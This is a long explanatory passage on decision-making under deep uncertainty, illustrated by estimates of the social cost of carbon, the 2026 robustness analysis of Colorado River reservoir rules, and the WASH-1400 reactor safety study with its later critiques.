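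Pindyck answers the defenders in a later paper, *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, arguing that a simpler, more transparent method would do better. In 2013 he had compared the problem to judging the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No data could give a reliable probability, so analysts worked with outcomes and probabilities that seemed plausible. He would ask economists and climate scientists how likely a climate catastrophe could plausibly be and how large the losses could plausibly be, then calculate how much avoiding those losses would be worth.

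This method also produces a number based on judgement, as Pindyck acknowledges. He saw a case for a carbon tax at the official value of the time, $21 or $33 per tonne, as a rough starting point to revise later. His disagreement with the defenders is therefore mostly about how to present the judgement. His argument is stronger where modellers obscure a guess about damage at 6°C with a complicated model when they could have stated it in two sentences. The defenders are right that refusing to give any number does not remove the guess.

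### The Kotz retraction

Economists have tried to replace guesses about climate damage with statistical estimates. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, published a prominent attempt in *Nature*. They used past weather and economic output in more than 1,600 regions to estimate how changes in climate affect growth. They concluded that the world was already committed to an income 19% lower within 26 years than it would be if the climate stayed the same.

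Other economists then found that the result relied heavily on faulty data for Uzbekistan from the late 1990s. Leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and adjusted their method. Their central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They judged the changes too large for a correction and retracted the paper in December 2025.

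The retraction shows how fragile this kind of estimate is. Uzbekistan produces well under 1% of the world's output, but its figures changed the estimated effect of weather on growth, and the projection applied that effect to every region for decades. The retraction does not show that climate damage is small, since even the estimate without Uzbekistan is well above DICE's for similar warming.

By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the paper's damage function into the climate scenarios it published in November 2024, which sharply raised their projected losses. Commercial banks use these scenarios to test their loans. A bank that reported the new losses had no practical way to notice the Uzbek figures behind them, but it could have run the same test with an older damage function and checked whether any lending decision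 changed.

### More than one distribution

A bank that compares two damage functions keeps them separate rather than merging them into one forecast. Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, argue for this approach in climate policy generally. They show 20 published distributions for climate sensitivity that disagree, especially about high values. Averaging them would require weights that account for how much the studies share data and methods, which nobody can measure.

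Heal and Millner want economists to consider rules that allow for ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds that Ellsberg described. Some, such as minimax regret and choosing the option with the best worst-case expected result, appeared earlier in the sea wall example. The smooth ambiguity model is less extreme. The analyst calculates a policy's average result under each distribution, weights the distributions by plausibility, and penalises the policy if those averages vary widely.

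Suppose two climate models seem equally plausible. Doing little has an expected loss of 2 under one model and 18 under the other, while cutting emissions has an expected loss of 11 under both. Doing little has the lower simple average, 10 compared with 11. But an ambiguity-averse government might square each expected loss before averaging, so that larger losses count for more. The average is then (4 + 324)/2 = 164 for doing little and 121 for cutting emissions, so the government cuts emissions.

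Heal and Millner report two applications to DICE. In the first, Woodward and Bishop considered a catastrophic case and Nordhaus's standard case, with a chance to change course in 2085. Under the rule that guards against the worst outcome, the best policy was to plan for the catastrophe and relax later if it did not appear. In the second, Millner, Dietz and Heal applied the smooth model to climate sensitivity. Ambiguity aversion raised the value of cutting emissions, in some cases dramatically. They also showed that this may not happen in every model, because the best level of cuts depends on how much each further cut achieves under the worrying distributions.

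These methods still require judgement, because someone has to choose the weights and the strength of the penalty. Heal and Millner accept that reasonable people may reject ambiguity aversion. Weitzman thought it might be unnecessary, since an ordinary expected-value calculation already leads to caution about what people don't know, provided the tails of its distributions don't understate the uncertainty. Allowing for ambiguity about climate sensitivity also does not change the damage function. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer et al., 2024) varied both the shape of that function and its parameters. With assumptions consistent with the EPA's and a discount rate of 2% or lower, its model supported keeping warming below 2°C in 2100 even if cutting emissions proved expensive.

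### The official American price

The American government has used very different prices for carbon within a few years. An interagency group set a central value of $21 in 2010 and raised it to $33 in 2013, using DICE and two similar models. Global ELR's *EPA Releases Updated Elevated Estimates for the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2024) reports that the first Trump administration used $1 to $7, with discount rates of 3 to 7%, and that the Biden administration used $51 in 2021, with a rate of 3%. Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less Than a Rich* explains that the first Trump administration reached its low figure partly by leaving out damage in other countries. The $51 was the Obama administration's estimate adjusted for inflation, so the change of government altered the price without any new finding about the climate.

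In December 2023, the EPA published new estimates and used them in a rule on pollution from oil and gas production. The Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists them in 2020 dollars per tonne.

| Year of emission | 2.5% discount rate | 2% discount rate | 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $120 | $190 | $340 |
| 2030 | $140 | $230 | $380 |
| 2050 | $200 | $310 | $480 |

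Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples the estimated social cost of carbon for 2020. The resulting range doesn't include other sources of uncertainty. The EPA used three damage models, based on local data, national data and a statistical summary of other studies. The Cost of Carbon Project's *Technical Elements* treats the similarity of their results as a sign of robustness. This is somewhat reassuring, but models can give similar results because they omit the same things. EPA (2024) acknowledged that its estimates still left out many kinds of climate impact, and EPA (2023), responding to peer reviewers, said that the estimates probably understated the damage.

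On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order disbanding the interagency group, withdrawing its estimates and directing the EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from every federal permit and regulation. In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where the law plainly required it. In February 2026, the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions.

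The executive order criticised the social cost of carbon for its weak empirical basis, much as Pindyck had. But Pindyck wanted action on climate change as insurance against a catastrophe, and did not think ignorance about the damage was a reason to wait. An agency that adds up a rule's costs in dollars but leaves out the damage from carbon dioxide is in effect valuing each tonne at zero, which no estimate discussed here supports.

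An agency can rely less on the official price by stating the carbon price at which each rule would break even. A rule that costs $100 per tonne passes a cost-benefit test at all the EPA's 2023 values but fails at $7. For emissions in 2020, a rule that costs $250 per tonne passes only at the 1.5% discount rate, so its supporters have to defend giving the future that much weight, or argue that the models leave out enough damage to make up the difference.

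## The Colorado River: choosing reservoir rules without a forecast

Like the analysts of Boston's reservoirs, planners on the Colorado River first look for the conditions in which each set of reservoir rules would fail. They then ask whether the river could get that dry.

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people and 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven American states and Mexico. The 1922 Colorado River Compact divided 15 million acre-feet (maf) a year equally between the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1,230 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf a year, bringing the total to 16.5 maf.

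The river carries less than that. Its natural flow is the amount that would pass Lees Ferry in Arizona if nobody upstream stored or used any water. That flow averaged 14.6 maf a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 maf from 2000 onwards. Since then, water users have made up much of the shortfall by drawing down Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, further downstream behind Hoover Dam.

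### Robust Decision Making and the 2012 study

Robust Decision Making grew out of the work at RAND in which Lempert, Popper and Bankes defined deep uncertainty. It has five steps.

1. Analysts and the parties to the decision list the uncertainties, the possible actions, the model that connects them and the measures of success.
2. The analysts simulate each strategy in hundreds or thousands of futures.
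3. An algorithm searches the results for conditions that the failures have in common. RAND's researchers call this scenario discovery.
4. The parties compare what each strategy costs with the failures it prevents.
5. The analysts design new strategies to deal with the remaining failures, and test those too.

Nobody has to supply a probability before the fourth step, and by then everyone can see which probabilities would change the choice.

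In 2010, the seven states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the big dams, began a study of the river's next 50 years. With RAND's help, they combined 1,959 streamflow sequences with six scenarios for water demand and two for reservoir operation, which made 23,508 futures. Some of the sequences came from measured flows, others from tree rings and climate models. One goal was to keep Lake Mead's surface more than 1,000 feet above sea level. Another was for the flow from the Upper to the Lower Basin to average at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over any ten years.

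Under the existing rules, Lake Mead tended to fall too low when the river's flow averaged below 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and below 13 million during an eight-year drought. Both conditions had already occurred, so planners could not dismiss them as products of a climate model. The Upper Basin's failures occurred under a steeper decline in flow that appeared only in projections.

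The study then tested adaptive plans, which replace each project's fixed starting date with signposts to watch and trigger values for starting the next project. Each year in the simulations, a manager checked the levels of both reservoirs and the previous five years of flow. When these fell below set values, the manager started the next project on a list that included desalination, water reuse and conservation. This avoided much needless spending in wet futures. Managers following the adaptive plans still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, partly because a few dry years do not show whether a long decline has begun.

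If supply declined, the two plans that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A plan that favoured projects with environmental benefits cost about $5 billion and protected the lake less well.

Evan Bloom extended the study in 2015 by modelling how a planner might revise her beliefs as each decade's flows came in. In one example, she begins in 2012 by assigning a 25% probability to a severe decline, 50% to a milder one and 25% to all other possibilities. The simulated river then declines severely. By 2040 she has ruled out the other possibilities, but she still can't tell whether the decline is the severe one or the milder one. Bloom also found that if the probability of a severe decline was about 30%, the projects in the study would probably not be enough, and planners would need to consider measures such as water pricing and markets.

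### 1,200 futures

The main rules for the two reservoirs date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. Before replacing them, the Bureau of Reclamation had to publish an environmental impact statement, which compares the options and their effects. It released a draft in January 2026 and the final version in July.

In earlier planning, the Bureau of Reclamation ran its river model over a set of streamflow sequences and reported the percentage of runs in which a reservoir fell too low. The bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft, explains that this percentage can depend heavily on which sequences the analyst picks. The bureau's final version, *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), acknowledges that such percentages failed to convey the real risks and helped leave the reservoirs poorly protected against the current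 drought.

For the new review, the agency assembled 400 streamflow sequences, or traces. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) gives their origins.

| Source | Traces |
|---|---|
| Measured flows, 1988–2023 | 36 |
| Climate models, half under RCP4.5 and half under RCP8.5 | 64 |
| Statistical model with a drying trend and large swings | 100 |
| Tree-ring record of a 16th-century drought | 50 |
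| Older climate models, with wet and dry spells in the order of the tree-ring record | 150 |

The agency used every trace from the first three sources. It chose the other 200 with an algorithm that fills gaps by repeatedly adding the trace least like those already in the set. It then combined each trace with a high, a middle and a low starting reservoir level, which made 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060.

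An option's robustness is the percentage of these futures in which it meets a goal. Each goal specifies whether a quantity must stay above or below a threshold, and how often. For example, Lake Powell might have to stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam cannot generate power and may not reliably pass enough water downstream.

The agency then used an algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, to find the conditions under which each option fails. For each statistic, such as a trace's driest single year or driest ten years, the algorithm picks a cut-off. At least 90% of the futures on the safe side of the cut-off must meet the goal, and the algorithm chooses the value that brings this share closest to 90%. The agency kept the statistic that best predicted failure across all the options.

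### A drought of 11.9 million acre-feet

The draft's Supply Driven option reflected talks among the states, but according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Description of Alternatives* (2026), the talks later moved away from it. Under this option, the yearly release from Lake Powell is mainly set at 65% of the average natural flow over the previous three years. If the natural flow stays at 12 maf, the release is 7.8 maf, which leaves 4.2 maf for upstream use and evaporation. If these take more than that, the lake falls.

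The algorithm found that Lake Powell is likely to drop below 3,500 feet under this option if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 maf a year over a ten-year drought. Flow averaged 11.8 maf a year in the driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021.

Analysts can agree on this finding even if they disagree about how probable such a drought is, because it describes what would happen to the lake if the drought came. That depends on the release rule, upstream use and the way water moves through the reservoirs. Suppose an analyst tests an option in 100 futures. It fails in the 40 with a severe drought and succeeds in the other 60, so its robustness is 60%. A colleague who expects a drier climate adds 40 more futures with severe droughts, and the option fails in those too. Its robustness falls to 60 out of 140, or 43%, but it still fails only in futures with a severe drought.

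The reader still has to decide whether the drought is plausible. That is easy here, because an equally dry decade ended as recently as 2021. Anyone who accepts that another could happen has a reason to worry about the option.

The cut-off depends partly on assumptions. The 90% standard is a share of futures, so a different mix of traces could move the cut-off somewhat. The gap between 11.9 and 11.8 is also less than 1%, and a modest error in the river model could exceed that.

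A related result in the final statement strengthens the conclusion. The agency asked whether Lake Powell would fall below 3,500 feet at least once between 2027 and 2036. For the Supply Driven option, the cut-off was an average of 12.5 maf over those ten years. Nine of the 111 ten-year periods since 1906 were that dry, and seven of those ended in 2000 or later.

### What the options achieved

The final statement compares six options. In the table, robustness is the share of futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, or Lake Mead above 975 feet, in every month from 2027 to 2039. The last column gives the highest average flow over 2027–2036 at which Lake Powell is likely to fail. Cuts are to deliveries from Lake Mead and include assumed reductions for Mexico.

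| Option | Largest yearly cut (maf) | Powell robustness | Mead robustness | Powell cut-off (maf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred, as modelled | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

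The options with larger cuts mostly protect the reservoirs better. Although the preferred option has a larger maximum cut than Enhanced Coordination, it protects Lake Powell less because it releases more water from the lake. The agency defended the option as a balance between protecting the dams and sparing water users.

No option performs well in the driest futures, in which the flow averages less than 10 maf a year over the first ten years. In those futures, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49% of months under the preferred option and in more than half under the two options that protect Lake Powell better.

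### Equal counting as a hidden probability

A robustness score counts each of the 1,200 futures equally, which implicitly treats them as equally likely, just as a council does when it averages over the 40 emission scenarios. The weight on each kind of future therefore depends on how the agency built the set, and nobody would choose these weights as a forecast. The older climate models supply four times as many traces as the measured flows, and the algorithm that filled the gaps selected for unusual traces.

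The agency's first reply is that it uses robustness only to rank the options. This works well when one option succeeds in every future in which another does, and in some others too, because it then ranks at least as high under any weights. For Lake Powell, dry futures cause the failures, so the large differences in the table probably do not depend much on the weights. Rankings are less secure when the scores are close. Supply Driven has a higher robustness score than Basic Coordination, but by the ten-year cut-off it fails in less severe droughts. The two measures, which cover slightly different periods, rank these options in opposite order.

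The ranking can also change when options fail in different kinds of future. Suppose 30 of 100 futures are dry. Option A meets a goal in 20 of the dry futures and 50 of the others. Option B meets it in 5 of the dry futures and all 70 of the others. B ranks higher, at 75% to A's 70%. If the dry futures count double, A scores 90 out of 130, or 69%, and B scores 80 out of 130, or 62%. So the choice between them depends on how much weight the dry futures deserve.

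The second reply, in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Affected Environment and Environmental Consequences* (2026), is that readers can judge likelihood after seeing the results. If a drought-sensitive option has a robustness of 90% over the full period, it fails mostly in the driest tenth of the traces, where the flow averages 11 maf or less over 34 years. Readers can then decide whether such a future is likely enough to matter. The agency also compares the cut-offs with the 100 traces that have a drying trend, about 85% of which include a decade drier than 2012–2021.

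This suits readers who want to apply their own beliefs, but the agency also applies its own. In the final statement, it calls the preferred option "reasonably unlikely" to be vulnerable over the next ten years. It bases this judgement of probability mainly on the historical record, in which no decade has been as dry as the option's cut-offs of about 10 maf. According to the same paragraph, 2017–2026 will probably average about 11.5 maf and replace 2012–2021 as the driest decade. It would also be the first decade dry enough to threaten Lake Mead if current operations continued, since the cut-off for that option is 11.6 maf.

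As in the port example, the agency could instead have stated how likely a decade below 10 maf would have to be to justify the larger cuts of a more protective option.

### Who chooses the range and the goals

The range of futures also depends on judgement. Before sampling from the older climate models' 5,600 traces, the agency removed 996 because their high flows looked dubious. This was a sensible precaution against making the set too wet, but about half of the final 400 traces are still wetter than the average since 1988, and most are wetter than the average since 2000.

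Castle, Fleck and colleagues (2026), six experts on the river, praised the draft's treatment of uncertainty but wanted the agency to judge the options mainly by dry futures. They counted half of the years from 2000 to 2025 as dry or critically dry (below 12 maf). The agency had sorted the record by three-year averages, which put only 7 of 25 years in those groups. Both counts can be right, since averaging smooths out single bad years, but they give very different impressions of what is normal. The final statement's main comparison leaves out the wetter futures and sorts the rest into four groups, from 12–13 maf down to below 10 maf.

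Castle and colleagues also objected that the draft assumed Upper Basin water use would be 40% to 50% above the recent average. The 2012 study varied demand across six scenarios, but the draft's main results use a single demand schedule, with alternatives in an appendix. The experts accepted that the effect on the main results did not look large, though high demand adds to the risk at Lake Powell and to the cuts downstream.

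Choosing the goals matters at least as much. Specialists set a preferred minimum level of performance for each resource, and the agency showed results for stricter and looser levels so that readers could choose a different one. The agency also put a version of its model online. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 sets of rules. The tool helped shape two of the options.

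However, robustness measures only whether the outcome in each future is favourable, as Zeff (2024) noted in a presentation on the river's models, so it has the same drawback as the Boston target. The agency partly made up for this by also reporting the share of months spent above each level and the average size of the cuts.

People also disagree about which goals should come first. The agency wanted to make water supplies more predictable. In *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026), the Colorado River District, which is in the Upper Basin, asked the agency to put "hydrologic reality" ahead of predictability for the Lower Basin. Castle and colleagues complained that the draft put a dollar value on farm losses but not on losses to cities and industry. Simulating more futures cannot show the agency how well an option does on something it has not measured.

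### The decision of August 2026

The agency had hoped the seven states would agree on a plan. They did not, and it published its own preferred option at the end of July. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the decision on 21 August. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reports that Lake Mead and Lake Powell had just reached record lows, and that together they held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. Lake Mead was at 27% of capacity and Lake Powell at 22% (Duhownik, *Arizona water use up in the air pending Nevada lawsuit*).

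The decision sets a framework of outer limits for 2027 to 2036, including cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet (maf) a year in the Lower Basin and yearly releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 maf. Within those limits, the government will issue detailed guidelines, normally every two years. The National Law Review's *Interior's Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) gives the cuts for 2027 and 2028.

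| State | Normal share (maf a year) | 2027–2028 (maf a year) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2.8 | 2.04 | 27.1% |
| California | 4.4 | 3.96 | 10% |
| Nevada | 0.3 | 0.25 | 16.7% |

The guidelines are meant to keep Lake Powell at or above 3,510 feet. Duhownik reports that if this requires cutting the release to 6 million acre-feet or less, the parties must discuss further cuts in the Lower Basin, possibly as early as June 2027.

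This is an adaptive plan, but a looser one than those in the 2012 study. In those plans, crossing a trigger started the next project on a list, so analysts could simulate the whole plan. Under the preferred option, crossing a trigger may only start a negotiation, so the agency had to model the option using assumed rules that fit within the framework's limits. The 58% score for Lake Powell applies to those assumed rules, and the actual rules for 2029 onwards could do better or worse.

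Because the rules are loose, nobody has to commit now to cuts that a few wet winters might make unnecessary, but Arizona cannot plan around a fixed schedule. The state's chief water official, Tom Buschatzke, objected in August to giving the federal government such wide discretion every two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As Colorado River reservoirs shrink, Arizona warns of a legal fight* (2026).

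### Who bears the cuts

The analysis found that going back to the rules from before 2007, as under No Action, would leave Lake Powell at risk even in decades much wetter than recent ones. Small cuts do not protect the reservoirs if the flow falls a little below its recent level, and even very large cuts may fail in the driest futures. States can accept these findings without accepting any particular climate forecast.

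The agency tested Supply Driven with two ways of dividing the same cuts in the Lower Basin. Under one, users with older rights lose water last, and under the other, users share the loss in proportion. Lake Powell's robustness was 35% either way. Lake Mead's was 69% when older rights had priority and 81% when users shared the loss, because the division affects how users store conserved water there. Analysts can use the model to find such side effects, but not to decide who should give up the water, such as whether a farm with an old right has a better claim than a newer suburb.

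The larger dispute is between the Upper and Lower Basin states. The Upper Basin states argue that they already get less water when snowfall is low, and they refused mandatory cuts. None of the options includes mandatory cuts for them, only voluntary savings of a few hundred thousand acre-feet a year. Castle and colleagues criticised this omission because 90% to 95% of the water available at and below Lake Mead comes from the Upper Basin. The review could not show how much mandatory cuts there would help, since no option included them.

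Holding back water in Lake Powell protects the dam but makes a legal fight over the Compact more likely. The Compact requires at least 75 maf to flow to the Lower Basin over any ten years, plus an allotment for Mexico. Arizona regards a lower figure as grounds to sue and to demand cuts upstream, and the Los Angeles Times reported in August that the flow could fall that low this year. In critically dry conditions, the median ten-year flow at the point where the basins meet is 73.9 maf under the preferred option and 70.6 maf under Enhanced Coordination.

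Nevada sued on 24 August. The state says the framework could cut its 300,000 acre-feet by more than 210,000, and that its share of the river provides 90% of the water used in the Las Vegas Valley (Riquelmy, *Nevada files suit over Colorado River plan*). It argues that the government broke the laws that govern the river and failed to study the harm to cities properly. Arizona and the Central Arizona Project, which carries river water to Phoenix and Tucson, then asked to join the case. Nevada wants the judge to strike down both layers of the decision, while Arizona wants to keep the two-year guidelines, which the Lower Basin states helped negotiate (KSUT, *Arizona joins Nevada in Colorado River lawsuit*, 2026).

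Interior Secretary Burgum predicts that the court will throw out Arizona's lawsuit because nobody can be "injured in theory" (ABC15, *Interior secretary warns Arizona over Colorado River lawsuit*). He also warns Arizona, which has the most junior water rights of the seven states, against letting a judge divide the water. The government has since asked for more time to respond (ABC15, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

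If Nevada wins, the agency may have to redo its study. It could then estimate the losses to cities and test mandatory cuts in the Upper Basin with the same 400 traces. The courts would still have to decide whether the government may impose such cuts, unless the seven states reach an agreement first.

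## Reactor safety: estimating accidents that had not happened

Planners on the Colorado River could compare each cut-off with more than a century of flow records. American nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had no such record for the accident that worried them most, a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. None of the country's commercial water-cooled reactors had ever had one, so the engineers had to estimate its probability from how often pumps and valves failed and people made mistakes.

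Earlier attempts to estimate the risk of reactor accidents had gone badly. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that in 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, admitted that nobody would ever know the exact probability. In the 1960s, a contractor calculated probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10^16 a year, but the AEC did not believe them. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an official history, points out that a reactor with the lowest probability would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident.

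In 1972, the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead a new attempt. His team of about 60 people took three years and spent about $4 million. By the time they finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator, and it published their work. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400, covers the two types of water-cooled reactor then in commercial use in the United States.

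### Two trees and two pumps

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. A fault tree starts with a system's failure and works back through the possible causes. Causes are joined by an "and" gate if all of them must occur, and by an "or" gate if one is enough.

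Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Two emergency pumps should then start, and either can keep the core covered with water. In the event tree, the core melts if the pipe breaks and emergency cooling fails. In the fault tree for emergency cooling, an "and" gate joins the two pump failures. If each pump fails once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands (0.01 × 0.01). The core then melts once in 10 million reactor-years.

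The two failures may not be independent. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both pumps. The probability that both fail is then

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

or about once in 900 demands. Core melts become about 11 times as frequent, although neither pump is any less reliable than before. Adding more pumps of the same kind hardly helps if the shared cause disables them all.

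| Emergency pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Rasmussen's team took failure rates from 77 sources, including other industries and the armed forces. The plausible values for a single component often differed by a factor of 10 or even 100. The team therefore gave each component a range and used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the ranges many times to see how far the results spread. They also counted the time systems were out of service for ordinary maintenance. A system that is shut off for an hour's testing every week is unavailable about 0.6% of the time, which can matter far more than the chance that one of its parts breaks.

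### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The team put the total probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and estimated that its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of about five. With the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 each year. They expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant. The molten core would eventually melt through the floor of the containment building around the reactor, but by then most of the radioactivity would have settled inside the building or would be trapped in the soil below. The report's executive summary compares the reactors with other hazards in the United States.

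| Hazard | Accidents killing at least 100 | Accidents killing at least 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Air crashes | Once in 2 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| Hurricanes | Once in 5 years | Once in 25 years |
| Earthquakes | Once in 20 years | Once in 50 years |
| Meteorites | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |
| 100 reactors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 1,000,000 years |

This comparison counts only people who die soon after the accident, which makes reactors look safer than the report's other figures do. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths, but the same summary gives about 170 additional cancers per year, mostly over a few decades.

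The comparison also puts very uncertain estimates beside well-measured ones. Dixy Lee Ray, who chaired the AEC, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice at poker. Bartel notes that critics found such comparisons inappropriate because poker odds are far better known.

Rasmussen's team expected people to doubt its smallest probabilities, such as one in a billion per reactor-year for the worst accidents, and explained how they arose. For one kind of accident, the calculation was roughly

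1/1,000 (pipe break) × 1/100 (safety system fails) × 1/10 (containment fails badly) × 1/1,000 (bad weather and many people nearby).

Only the second and third factors depend on the plant's safety systems and containment. The team argued that even a gross error in the system failure rates would make the worst accident only about 100 times as likely. This is a good answer to a general distrust of tiny probabilities, but the multiplication is valid only if each factor accounts for the others. An earthquake, for example, might both break the pipe and disable the pumps. The team looked for such links and found none that mattered much.

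### The Lewis review

Members of Congress complained that the summary made the results look too certain, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure the error bounds were "greatly understated".

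Lewis and colleagues' most striking example concerns common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several parts. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to enter the core. One rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in 10^12 times. If one in 100 of the single-rod failures has a cause that disables all three, they fail together once in a million times. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, the square root of their product, and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the procedure's arbitrariness "boggles the mind". They preferred an analysis in which NRC staff used actual experience, including a German reactor whose shutdown system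 had failed in a test. That analysis gave a probability of shutdown failure four to five times the Rasmussen study's estimate.

Lewis and colleagues found a similar fault in the analysis of a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, which damaged more than 1,600 electrical cables. The last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because they had used up their compressed air. Rasmussen's team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues remarked that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just run 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15% chance of running 500 on the next.

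The review also objected that the team had examined only two reactors in detail but applied the results to 100, and questioned whether fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the study claimed. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish. At the time, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate were 1 in 100 reactor-years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no core melts in 300, so almost all the support for the figure of 1 in 20,000 came from the model.

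The nuclear industry disagreed with the review on some points. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), the industry's research institute, EPRI, concluded that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow but not necessarily "greatly" so. A contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the error bounds were too narrow by a factor of 13, but that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high.

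The NRC's chairman sent Congress the agency's response on 18 January (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the method, mainly to compare accident sequences and designs.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a pump failed in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. Rising pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted.

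Rasmussen's team had anticipated several parts of this accident. Most safety work had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the team found that small leaks contributed more to the risk. It had estimated that a relief valve would fail to close about one time in 100. It had also predicted that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, and in this accident little radiation reached the public. The damage inside the plant was less than the team expected from a core melt because the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

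The team had not identified the exact sequence, in particular that operators would shut off the pumps because of a misleading instrument. Bartel adds that the reactor had a different design from the one the team had analysed. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave too little attention to small leaks and human error, although WASH-1400 had identified both as important. The accident restored WASH-1400's reputation, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

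### Comparing the estimate with the record

The world's commercial reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at the study's rate is about one. There have been more, including three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan that resulted from an earthquake and tsunami in 2011. The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, destroyed a reactor of a type the study did not cover.

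The dispute since Fukushima is partly about what to count. The last column gives the probability of at least that many events if they occur independently and the expected number is one.

| What to count | Number | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, without Chernobyl | 2 | 26% |
| Accidents, with Chernobyl | 3 | 8% |
| Damaged cores, without Chernobyl | 4 | 2% |
| Damaged cores, with Chernobyl | 5 | 0.4% |

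The estimate looks much worse if we count damaged cores instead of accidents, but the same wave caused all three core failures at Fukushima, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Counting only accidents, however, hides the fact that one common cause can destroy several reactors. Even five cores in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of 1 in 4,000, which is at the edge of the study's factor-of-five range. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the central estimate was too low for the world's reactors. The record is much harder to reconcile with the industry contractor's view that the estimate was 12 times too high.

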